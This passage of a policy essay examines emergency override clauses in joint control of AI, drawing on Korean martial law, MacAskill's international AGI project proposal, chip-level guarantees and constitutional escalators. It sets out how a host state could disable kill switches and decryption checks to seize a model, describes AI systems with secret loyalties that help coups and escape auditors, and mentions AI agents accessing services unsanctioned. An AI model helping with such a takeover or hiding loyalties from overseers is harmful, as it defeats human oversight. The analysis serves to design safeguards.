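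In the insurrection case, former President Yoon told the appeal court that he had meant only to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026). That defence fits badly with his earlier talk of eradicating anti-state forces, and warning an opposition party is not a constitutional ground for martial law.

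In the drone case, prosecutors said Yoon sent drones over Pyongyang in October and November 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a reason for martial law. His lawyers said the flights were a response to thousands of balloons carrying rubbish that the North had sent across the border. OhmyNews, a Korean news site, reports that the appeal court agreed with the prosecutors about the purpose of the flights. The judges noted that the flights went ahead despite military chiefs' advice to be cautious, and continued when no balloons were coming. They also relied on notes from a general's phone about provoking a reaction from the North.

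The court shortened the sentence because it found some of the alleged harm to military interests unproven. One of the three judges would have dismissed the charge as a duplicate of the insurrection case. The court closed most of the hearings because they dealt with military secrets, and it has not published its judgment, so outsiders cannot check all of its reasoning.

If the finding stands, any rule that relies on defining an emergency precisely has a weakness, because a leader who can create the defined conditions can meet the definition at will. A could likewise stage a break-in at its own data centre, and the log would accurately record an intruder.

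Two years after the declaration, the Korean news agency News1 (2026) reported that most of Yoon's helpers accused of major roles, including generals, had received heavy sentences at their first trials and were appealing. The supreme court had sent Han Duck-soo's case back to a lower court.

A future president could pardon Yoon even after a final life sentence, as happened with Chun. A court sentenced Chun to death in 1996 and another reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, but the president pardoned him in December 1997, about two years after his arrest.

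## Joint control of AI and the override that could end it

The agreement between A, B and C is invented, but researchers have proposed similar arrangements between countries. Two are detailed enough to show what each party could still do if another took over in an emergency. One divides votes, data centres and the AI model among governments, while the other builds a consent requirement into the chips.

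### Nine founders and a divided model

The philosopher William MacAskill describes the first in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for the research organisation Forethought. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together.

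The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project without its approval.

The US would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Voting power would be proportional to shares, except that companies could buy shares but not vote.

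The US could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks it makes American participation more feasible. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could block such a decision, and so could the US alone.

MacAskill includes the founders' test in his summary but not in the draft treaty he attaches. Leaving it out could let the US make major decisions alone. If companies bought the entire 23%, and the project counted only the shares that carry votes, the US would have 52 votes out of 77, just over the two-thirds needed.

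The draft treaty also treats enforcement as a major decision. The other members have at most 48% of the votes, so they could not punish the US without its consent. The US would be in the same position as a group of validators who can keep their own fines off a blockchain.

MacAskill relies on physical safeguards to stop the US from taking over. Half the data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches that shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed. MacAskill expects to be wrong about many of the specifics, and offers them to give critics something concrete to examine.

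### Chips that need several signatures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. The second processor could prove claims about how the owner uses the chip without revealing the details. It could also block any computation that breaks a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control those rules. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain, and early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules.

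In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out how states might share that control. In their basic design, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, each with its own digital key. A chip accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them. Each set of rules also expires, perhaps after three months, and the chip locks if its owner hasn't installed the next set by then.

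If the approvers could not agree on new rules, every chip would eventually lock, and a single state could extract concessions by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules. That number is hard to choose. If there are three approvers and an extension takes one signature, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in some of its data centres. If an extension takes two signatures, no state can do this alone, but any two can make demands of the third by threatening to let the chips lock.

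The states could instead vote on new rules, with, say, six of nine signatures needed. One state could then no longer block a rule that everyone else wanted, but six states could agree on a rule that slowed the chips or models used mainly by one of the others. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

The basic design has no emergency override, so a state that discovers a dangerous gap in the rules cannot close it alone. A state also cannot suddenly free its chips from joint control by leaving the agreement. If it can manufacture chips without the second processor, it can leave gradually, which gives the others time to react.

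The most serious danger is that one state secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips. Its rivals would still be bound, and it could veto any change that would release them. If it could also block extensions, it could let their chips lock while its own kept running, turning the power to stop a rule-breaker's chips against the reviewers.

### A 72-hour override by the host

MacAskill's proposal has no emergency exception either, so suppose the founders add one like A's. The exception would let the US, as host of half the machines, run the project alone for 72 hours and answer to the other members afterwards.

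The danger depends mainly on whether the override lets the host decrypt the model. If it does, the host may end the 72 hours with a readable copy, which the others could not recall, just as they could not recall weights published on the internet. If it doesn't, the host can cut connections and suspend accounts but still needs five other founders to read the stored weights. Even then some risk remains, because the weights must be in usable form while the machines run the model. Chips like those Petrie and colleagues propose could reduce this risk by encrypting the weights before they leave the chip.

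The other members' powers would change as follows:

| Power | Before the override | During the 72 hours | Once the host has a readable copy and controls the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Any four founders can block a major decision | The override suspends this power | The others can vote, but the host can ignore them |
| Withholding decryption | Any four founders can refuse | Works only if the override excludes decryption | Does not affect the host's copy |
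| Kill switches | Can stop the machines | Can stop them if the host has not disabled the switches | Useless on the host's soil if the host has disabled them |
| Cutting chip supplies | Can deter the host or slow its growth | Too slow to matter | Still limits growth, but existing chips keep working |
| Outside pressure | Can deter the host | Mostly too slow, apart from threats | Still possible, but weaker if AI has made the host more powerful |

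Votes and decryption keys stop constraining the host because they work by withholding consent that it no longer needs. The host would still have its copy of the AI after its authority over the project expired on schedule at 72 hours.

Of these powers, only the kill switches could physically stop the host in time. Suppose there are five data centres on American soil, and each switch has an independent 0.9 chance of working. The host would then have a 41% chance of keeping at least one centre running. If it needed at least three to use the model effectively, its chance would be below 1%. These figures understate the host's chances if it has prepared, because whatever lets it disable one switch will probably work on the others.

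The other founders would also have to decide whether to use the switches before they knew if the emergency was real. Suppose they see a 5% chance that the host is using the emergency as cover for a takeover. Shutting down during an honest emergency would do 20 units of harm, and allowing a takeover would do 1,000. They should then shut the machines down, because a shutdown does 19 units of harm on average and waiting does 50. They should wait only if they think the chance of a takeover is below about 2%. The host would have to convince several governments of its honesty within hours, which is roughly what the override was supposed to make unnecessary.

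The switches could also work in the host's favour. MacAskill would give access to the leaders of all the founding members, including the American president. If the host can shut down data centres abroad, it can begin its override by stopping the half of the machines it does not control.

This matters because the other founders might otherwise match the host. They hold eight of the nine parts of the encrypted model, and any six of them could decrypt it and run it in the data centres outside the US. The host would then have no monopoly, but there would be two uncontrolled copies instead of one. If the host has already shut down those data centres, the others would be in a weak position because they gave up training rival models when they joined.

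The remaining checks on the host are mostly outside the agreement. MacAskill lists threats that other countries could make to persuade the US to join, such as withholding the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips, closing their markets to American AI, or even attacking data centres. They could make the same threats after an override. A chip embargo might hurt the host badly within a few years, so the override would not be decisive as long as the suppliers could keep up the embargo. But the suppliers would lose a major customer, and the host could offer any one of them a separate deal.

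### Replacing the people who might refuse

The discussion so far has treated the host as a single person, but a government that seized the project would need engineers to copy the model, guards to keep inspectors out, and officials to defend its actions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need for accomplices. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, but advanced AI could let a leader replace them with systems loyal only to him.

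In the earlier example, a plan that needed three independent helpers, each with a 0.8 chance of agreeing, worked 51% of the time. If the prize was 100 and nine in ten failed attempts were punished, a sanction of about 117 would deter the plan. If software replaced two of the helpers, the plan would work 80% of the time, and deterring it would require a sanction of 444. If software replaced all three, the plan would be certain to work and no sanction could deter it.

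Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this might happen. AI systems could be openly loyal to whoever leads an institution. They could appear to serve the institution while secretly serving somebody else, such as the head of the company that built them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

Open loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup from the start. In one scenario, the armed forces buy robots during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots might then carry out an illegal order without the hesitation that South Korea's soldiers showed in 2024.

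Emergency powers make this more likely, because a government in a crisis may deploy AI quickly and with little oversight. A broad override could add to this danger if it let the host change the model as well as run it. MacAskill wants the founders to agree on limits that keep the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. A host that could retrain the model during the 72 hours might remove those limits while the other members could not vote.

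An AI system could also refuse illegal orders itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train systems to obey the law and not to help with coups. A refusal built into every copy might be more dependable than individual soldiers' consciences. But Davidson et al. recognise that commanders may not trust a machine to decide which orders are lawful, and that a leader could use AI advisers to make an illegal order look legitimate.

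Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power. They still think the safeguards would help, because one person cannot remove all of them, and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never consider a coup. A leader who did seize power would be much less likely to be punished than Fujimori was. They suggest that such a ruler might replace even his closest allies with AI and stay in power indefinitely. His yearly chance of losing control could then be close to zero, whereas it had to exceed about 7% to deter the night manager.

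### How fast, and how decisive?

The argument about coups depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that such AI was far beyond the systems of the time and acknowledged broad disagreement about when, if ever, it would arrive. The open or secret loyalties of AI systems would also matter much less if governments and armies kept AI out of important roles. Armed forces have good reason to be cautious, but competition with a rival might lead them to use AI in those roles anyway.

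Aarne and Petrie doubt that a country could turn an advantage in AI into a decisive one within hours. They consider an agreement in which each side can detect a violation by the other almost immediately and respond in kind. The violator would have to finish something decisive before the response, which Aarne and Petrie did not find particularly plausible in 2025.

Their doubt is reasonable, but a 72-hour override would make a takeover easier. The other members expect unusual activity during a declared emergency, so they may take longer to recognise a takeover. The host also doesn't have to defeat them in three days, only make their votes, keys and switches ineffective. It can then use the model for months to build its advantage. Its success would depend on whether the model strengthened it faster than an embargo or an alliance could weaken it.

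Aarne and Petrie also offer a simple model of when two rival powers would keep to an agreement. Each values cooperation at 1, winning a race to develop AI at W, and losing at 0. A race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability d. If there is no catastrophe, the side that breaks the agreement first wins with probability w. Breaking it therefore pays if:

W × (1 − d) × w > 1

With W at 1.5 and d at 0.1, a country should break the agreement only if its chance of winning is above 0.74. If the host would ordinarily have a 0.6 chance, breaking the agreement is worth 0.81 to it, less than the 1 it gets from cooperating. If the override gave it a head start that raised that chance to 0.8, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.08. The clause would then make a stable agreement unstable, even though the host was no more ambitious than before.

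The result depends heavily on how much the host values winning. If it values winning at 2, the threshold falls from a 0.74 chance to 0.56. Aarne and Petrie also admit that treating defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe is unrealistic and makes racing look less attractive than it is. If losing were worth 0.2 to the host, the original threshold of 0.74 would fall to about 0.70.

Nuclear weapons are another reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. A country that can destroy the host's cities has some protection, however advanced the host's software. Aarne and Petrie warn that new technology, such as much better missile defence, might undermine this deterrent, and that nobody could easily verify that a state was not developing such technology. MacAskill's founders would have less of this protection than a rival bloc, because Britain is the only founder besides the US with nuclear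 weapons, and most of the others rely on the US to protect them.

A more basic objection is that a joint project might itself make a takeover worthwhile. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it can slow down when the technology becomes dangerous. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If several companies had comparable systems, seizing one would give the host a smaller advantage. But those companies might also race one another and take less care over safety. MacAskill supports the project only tentatively, and lists concentrated power and slow, bureaucratic decisions among its dangers.

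The case for joint control is stronger if a single project is going to exist anyway. An override clause in such a project deserves more suspicion than one in an agreement between competing companies, because the founders would have no comparable system to fall back on.

### Who can send today's reviewers away?

Both proposals are for the future. Outside review at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, took a more modest form in late 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Evaluators can examine a company's work and publish what they find, but unlike MacAskill's founders, they have no vote, decryption key or kill switch.

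Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to narrow the gap between its understanding of its systems and that of evaluators.

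METR's freedom to publish is a real protection. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication, though it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two defined in advance. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the removals were justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

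Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station examiners on site. But a bank examiner works for the regulator, and the bank cannot send her away. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, which the company could withdraw unless their contract prevents it. METR's main recourse would then be to say publicly that Anthropic had done so.

Money can also compromise a reviewer's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company while doing other significant business with it. A reviewer who might lose a large contract may soften her findings even if nobody threatens to dismiss her.

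OpenAI's reviewers have less freedom. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and the staff responsible where an evaluation needs it. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other observers have reached similar conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be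 enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

These reviews are also short. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of six weeks. Short trials are a sensible way to begin, but OpenAI could decline to invite back an assessor it disliked instead of dismissing it, which gives an assessor who wants to return a reason not to offend the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI is acting voluntarily. He also finds that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment, though he hopes it will lead to something stronger.

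Reviewers also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the company could weaken a review without interfering with the evaluators themselves.

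Even welcome reviewers can struggle to keep up. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had warned that auditors might miss secret loyalties if their AI was weaker than the developer's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence the company's decisions.

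Six technology companies made a broader promise on 29 September by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

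CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. A company that hires its own auditor can presumably also replace it. The board committee is harder for managers to control, because it can demand answers from them. But a founder who holds most of the shareholders' votes can usually replace the directors.

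Public authorities are harder to remove. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and produce documents. The companies cannot fire the commissioners, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can fire them at will. The commission could review a company that abused an override, but it would be a weak check on a president who had ordered the override.

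California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes as about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, including the Hugging Face attack. State voters elect him, so neither OpenAI nor the president can dismiss him. He can ask a court to sanction the company, but he is not inside it when its engineers start the next training run, whereas METR's staff may be.

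## Override rules that leave the reviewers able to act

The agreement between A, B and C limits how long A may act alone but not what A may do in that time. B and C could rewrite the exception so that they would still be able to judge A after an abuse and hold it accountable. But each rule that helps them do this also makes some real emergencies harder to handle.

### Putting the reviewers out of reach

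The first rule is that an override should not be able to change the voting rules, the log, the reviewers or its own expiry date. Hindenburg's emergency powers lacked this limit, because he could dissolve the parliament that was entitled to cancel his decrees.

Germany's present constitution, the Basic Law, provides for a "state of defence" if an armed attack is under way or imminent. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) cites Article 115g, under which nobody may impair the status or work of the Federal Constitutional Court or its judges. If parliament cannot meet, a joint committee from both chambers replaces it. The committee may change the law governing the Court only if the Court agrees that the change is needed to keep the Court working. Under other articles, the committee may not amend the constitution, and nobody may dissolve the Bundestag, the elected chamber, during a state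 of defence.

Requiring the Court's consent to changes in its rules is more practical than freezing them, since an attack that killed several judges might force the others to work differently. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows whether the protection would hold. For decades, an ordinary majority could also change the number of judges or the length of their terms in peacetime. Parliament wrote both into the constitution only in December 2024. B and C would leave the same gap if they protected their reviewers during an override but let A outvote or replace them the week before.

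Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require when a grave threat interrupts the normal working of the state. It also lets Parliament meet while the powers are in use and forbids the president to dissolve the National Assembly, so Ackerman's description of it as putting nothing off limits is slightly too strong. Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used it, after generals in Algeria rebelled in April 1961. The rebellion collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September.

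The deputies kept their seats but could do little. In September the Assembly's president refused to accept a motion of censure against the government, and the following year France's highest administrative court ruled that it could not review the decision to invoke Article 16. Reviewers therefore need to keep their powers as well as their seats. Since 2008, 60 deputies or 60 senators have been able to ask the Constitutional Council after 30 days whether the emergency still meets the conditions, and after 60 days the Council must examine the question without being asked. In both cases it can only publish an opinion.

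Ackerman doubts that written limits restrain a president by themselves, because he can always find clever lawyers to stretch them. Limits enforced by software are harder to argue around. In a design described by He and Yu, a program called a broker alone holds the credentials for changing an organisation's cloud systems. If neither the broker nor the target system can enforce some limit on a command, the broker rejects the command. B and C could require every limit in their agreement to be enforceable in the same way.

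A similar rule can protect the log. In *Proof-Gated Publication*, a design for publishing large data tables, Khan (2026) notes that a team that makes an error often owns the account holding the evidence. The design therefore stores proofs in an independent account from which the team cannot delete them, and publishes nothing until the proof passes. A's emergency commands could likewise wait until B's or C's computers had stored the log entry. But an intruder who cut the links to both would also stop A from responding, so the parties would want a third recorder somewhere else.

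This rule also prevents A from suspending one of C's reviewers when she really is working with the intruder, and no technology removes that drawback.

### Making the override expire

An official who decides when an emergency ends may never end it. The Roman republic dealt with this by limiting dictators to six months. The consul who appointed a dictator could not appoint himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three centuries and says none broke the time limit. He thinks the model would not suit a modern country, which might have to replace a leader like Winston Churchill just when it needed him.

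He proposes what he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator" for the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when a government may want to detain suspects without the usual evidence:

| Period | Votes needed in the legislature |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | None |
| Next two or three months | A simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Each later period of two months | 80% |

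A government might try to avoid the higher thresholds by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one. Ackerman would prevent this by lowering the threshold for a new emergency only gradually, on the same timetable by which it rose. He also expects the need for growing majorities to give a government more reason to hide its mistakes. Opposition parties would therefore hold most seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to every document. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, he says he has "no stake in these particular details".

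The main advantage of Ackerman's rule is that the emergency ends if the legislature does nothing. Under American law, an emergency can continue without any vote by Congress. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has been able to end a national emergency only by a measure that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the measure, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the required two-thirds. The president needed the support of just over a third of one house to keep his powers, whereas under Ackerman's rule he would eventually need 80%.

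South Africa has a simpler escalator. Its National Assembly can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority, for up to three months, but every later extension needs 60% of its members, or 240 of 400. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 seats, so it could have kept renewing an emergency indefinitely without votes from other parties. A further step to 70% would have prevented this. The party won 159 seats in 2024, so it would now need other parties' votes to reach even 60%.

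Cole (2004) objects that the 80% step would let 21% of legislators end an emergency that the other 79% thought was real. People can underestimate a threat as well as panic about it, and some threats last for years. He also argues that an emergency's duration is rarely the main harm. The Palmer Raids, the American mass arrests of suspected radicals around 1920, took only a couple of months. Ackerman's plan requires a hearing after 45 to 60 days, so many detainees would go home before the first supermajority vote.

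Cole's most damaging point is that a government can avoid the escalator by using its ordinary powers. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the attorney general a new power to detain foreign suspects, subject to court review. More than two years later he had not used it, but he had detained over 5,000 people under older immigration and criminal laws, which had fewer safeguards.

South Africa's response to Covid-19 supports this. The government never declared a state of emergency. Instead, it relied for two years on a disaster law that let a minister renew emergency measures each month without a vote. That law did not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights, so the rising vote thresholds for extending a state of emergency may still have kept it from using the strongest powers.

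Other critics think the emergency label itself does harm. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, imagine an attack on a shopping mall that kills a dozen people, and ask how a politician could tell the victims' families that it was not an emergency. They think preventing terrorism mostly takes patient, year-round work with information, which calls for limited, lasting powers rather than the sweeping powers that Ackerman's scheme grants for a few months. They also warn that repeated votes might push legislators towards extremes. By their account, Ackerman (2004) replied in *This Is Not a War* that this kind of evidence suits juries better than legislatures.

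With only three parties, the level of agreement required has to rise in large steps. A might act alone for 12 hours, with one other party's agreement for up to 72, and after that only if all three agreed. Cole's objection about duration is stronger here than for detention, because A could copy the model in far less than 12 hours. An expiry date stops A from keeping its emergency power indefinitely, but it doesn't prevent harm that A can complete before the power expires.

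### Two keys for acts that nobody can reverse

The agreement can require consent beforehand for actions that could cause the fastest and most permanent harm. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 nuclear-armed American Thor missiles. British crews operated the missiles, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. A nuclear launch required a British officer to turn a key that started the launch sequence and an American officer to turn another that armed the warhead.

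So neither government could use the missiles without the other. The missiles stood above ground and took about 15 minutes to prepare, so a surprise attack might have destroyed them while the governments were still talking. Requiring a second key would have done little harm in a crisis that built up over several days, but a great deal in one that began with incoming missiles.

A consent requirement is also only as strong as its enforcement. In 1960, members of a congressional committee touring NATO bases found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American sentry with a rifle. The United States then began fitting its weapons in Europe with coded locks. When American cruise missiles arrived in Britain in 1983, the British government could have had its own key if it had bought the missiles, but it had chosen not to. It accepted instead a promise of joint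 decision, which may well have been sincere but could not have stopped a launch.

In the three-party agreement, this rule would cover wiping servers, releasing the model's weights, retraining the model and giving anyone a lasting copy. B and C would each keep a key on equipment that A does not control. Their consent should also be narrow, so that B's permission to wipe one server at ten past two would not let A wipe ten more at three. He and Yu's second design, which decides whether an AI agent's proposal may go ahead, ties each approval to one exact action and the evidence for it. The approval expires, and the organisation can cancel it at any time before the action. The organisation can also require stricter approval for a whole class of actions, so that an irreversible act does not go ahead just because its total risk score is low.

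If the broker cannot check whether somebody has cancelled an approval, it blocks the action. That is the right default against a scheming A, but such checks are most likely to fail during an attack on the network.

Whoever holds the second key can also demand something in return for using it. Suppose A loses 300 if it waits until morning to wipe the servers. B could demand anything worth up to 300 to A for turning its key at once, perhaps A's vote on another matter. The agreement could require the same review for refusals as for overrides and penalize a party that sold its consent. This would discourage open blackmail, but B could always claim that it had only wanted to be sure the wipe was justified.

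### Letting one party stop the system

A party that can stop the system but not start it seems much less dangerous. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, gives a small group called the pause guardian this kind of power. The guardian can halt new loans and several other functions, but only the wider membership can restart them. The guardian can never prevent users from repaying a loan or withdrawing their money.

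Stopping a system can greatly limit the damage. In October 2022 an attacker created coins worth more than $500 million on BNB Chain, a blockchain associated with the exchange Binance. The validators halted the whole chain, which limited the loss to roughly $100 million but also made every honest user wait several hours.

Whether a stop is harmless depends on who relies on the system. If B's entire business ran on it, a week's shutdown by A might bankrupt B, which would remove a reviewer without changing the voting rules. A stop can also cause losses that a restart does not reverse. Lending services like Compound protect lenders by selling a borrower's collateral when its price falls, so a guardian that paused those sales during a crash could leave lenders unpaid. The kill switches in the nine-founder project carry a similar danger.

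Poland's old parliament shows the harm an unlimited veto can do. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could object and end a session, cancelling everything it had already agreed. Neighbouring powers paid deputies to do this. During the reign of Augustus III (1733 to 1763), only one session passed any laws. The country had other weaknesses, but parliament's inability to vote taxes for the army on most occasions left it poorly placed to resist when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it up between 1772 and 1795.

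Any stop that A orders should therefore be short, and B and C should be able to end it sooner by voting together. The stop should leave essential services, the log, and the channels that alert B and C running. A party that has ordered one stop might also need another party's consent to order a second that month. Otherwise A could make a 12-hour stop permanent by repeating it twice a day.

### Deposits and delays

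A deposit deters only if it is still there when the reviewers reach a verdict. The theorems about slashing therefore depend on locking deposits for longer than the evidence takes to arrive. Banks have a similar problem because a bad loan can look profitable for years. Since 2015, British rules have required large banks to be able to reclaim bonuses from senior staff for at least seven years.

In the Australian incident, OpenAI's email came 83 days after the AI agent accessed the Medicare service. If A could withdraw its deposit after 60 days, it might have its money back before B and C knew that anything had happened, so six months would be safer. All three deposits must always stay in place because nobody knows when an emergency will come. If each party deposits 200 and could earn 5% on the money elsewhere, the rule costs the three of them a total of 30 a year in lost earnings, even if nobody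 ever uses the override.

A delay can also protect people from rule changes. Arbitrum, a network that handles Ethereum transactions more cheaply, makes ordinary changes wait for more than a week after token holders approve them, so that users who object can withdraw their money first. A security council of twelve elected members can skip the wait in an emergency if nine of them agree, but it must explain its decision afterwards.

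The council is thus a kind of accountable override, and a powerful one, because it could immediately remove the waiting period. Users rely mainly on the difficulty of corrupting nine people. If each member had an independent 0.5 probability of joining an abuse, nine or more would join about 7% of the time. Members who knew and trusted one another would be less independent. L2BEAT, a group that rates such networks, gives its highest grade only if users have at least 30 days to leave and the council can act immediately only on errors that the software can prove.

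In 2021, Compound's members approved an update with a mistake that let some users claim far too many reward tokens, putting about $80 million at risk. Everyone soon knew about the fault, but any correction had to go through a process lasting about seven days, and the pause guardian had no power over these payments. The delay left time for somebody to trigger a function that added roughly another $65 million to the amount at risk before the correction took effect.

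Leaving is also harder for B and C than for someone with coins to withdraw. They would need to take something with them, such as their data and a copy of the last model that all three had approved. Otherwise, a month's notice of a hostile rule change only gives them time to object. But if they can take the model, every departure creates another copy of a powerful system outside joint control. For a dangerous enough model, B and C might sensibly give up the right to a copy and ask for a veto over rule changes instead.

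### Enforcers with their own means

Deposits and votes work only if someone can act on them when A refuses to cooperate. In December 2016 Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia for 22 years, lost an election, conceded defeat and then changed his mind. He challenged the result in the Supreme Court, which did not have enough judges to hear the case. Two days before his term ended, he declared a state of emergency, and the legislature extended his term by three months.

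The winner, Adama Barrow, took his oath in the Gambian embassy in neighbouring Senegal. Troops from a West African regional bloc crossed the border the same day, and Jammeh flew into exile two days later. He had used the emergency to disable the reviewers inside the country, but he could not dismiss Senegal's soldiers.

The rescue depended on neighbours that were willing to send an army much stronger than his. They also let him leave without a trial, which gave him a reason not to fight but left his victims waiting for one. Outside enforcers choose their own terms, and B and C could not assume that a court or a government would care about their agreement as much as they did.

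They can still make it easier for outsiders to act. A bank could hold the deposits and pay out on the order of an arbitrator whom A cannot replace. B and C could run their own data centres, with their own staff controlling entry. Their telephones, locks and copies of the agreement should not depend on the joint system, or A could disable their means of enforcement with the same command that disabled their votes.

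### Whether law restrains anyone in an emergency

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would expect most of these rules to fail in a government. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they argue that law does little to restrain a modern president, especially in a crisis. Legislators and judges know less than he does, act more slowly, and do not want the blame if something goes wrong. Posner and Vermeule argue that politics does restrain him, because he needs the public to trust him and his party wants to win the next election. A president who wants that trust may limit himself, for instance by giving members of the other party important posts.

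Although Cole believes in legal limits, he gives good evidence for the first part of this view. A 1973 law requires a president to withdraw troops from hostilities within 90 days if Congress has not approved, but by 2004 Congress had acted to enforce it only once. Another law requires Congress to consider every six months whether each national emergency should continue, which Congress had never done as of 2004.

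The usual reply is that political restraint itself depends on law, as Aziz Huq argued in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, his 2012 review of the book. Voters can punish a president only if the law guarantees an election, and a clear legal rule helps them and his own officials recognise that he has gone too far. The night of martial law in South Korea fits this argument well. The citizens at the gates exerted political pressure, but they did so to help legislators reach a vote whose legal effect everybody understood.

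Cole adds that courts often fail to restrain the government during a crisis but still limit what it can do in the next one. American judges upheld convictions for anti-war speech during the First World War, but later rulings made such prosecutions almost impossible. Courts must also hear people whom politicians can safely ignore. Judges freed eleven of Cole's clients, whom the government had detained on secret evidence, after he had failed to interest Congress in their cases.

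Posner and Vermeule are probably right that a limit on paper does little if nobody with power has a reason to enforce it. But a decisive override threatens the political restraints they rely on as much as legal ones, because a leader who can postpone the election and close the newspapers has less need of public trust. A also faces less political pressure than a president, since it has customers and perhaps a regulator, but no voters. B and C therefore have more reason than a legislature to rely on locks and keys that work regardless of what A's lawyers say.

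### The rewritten agreement

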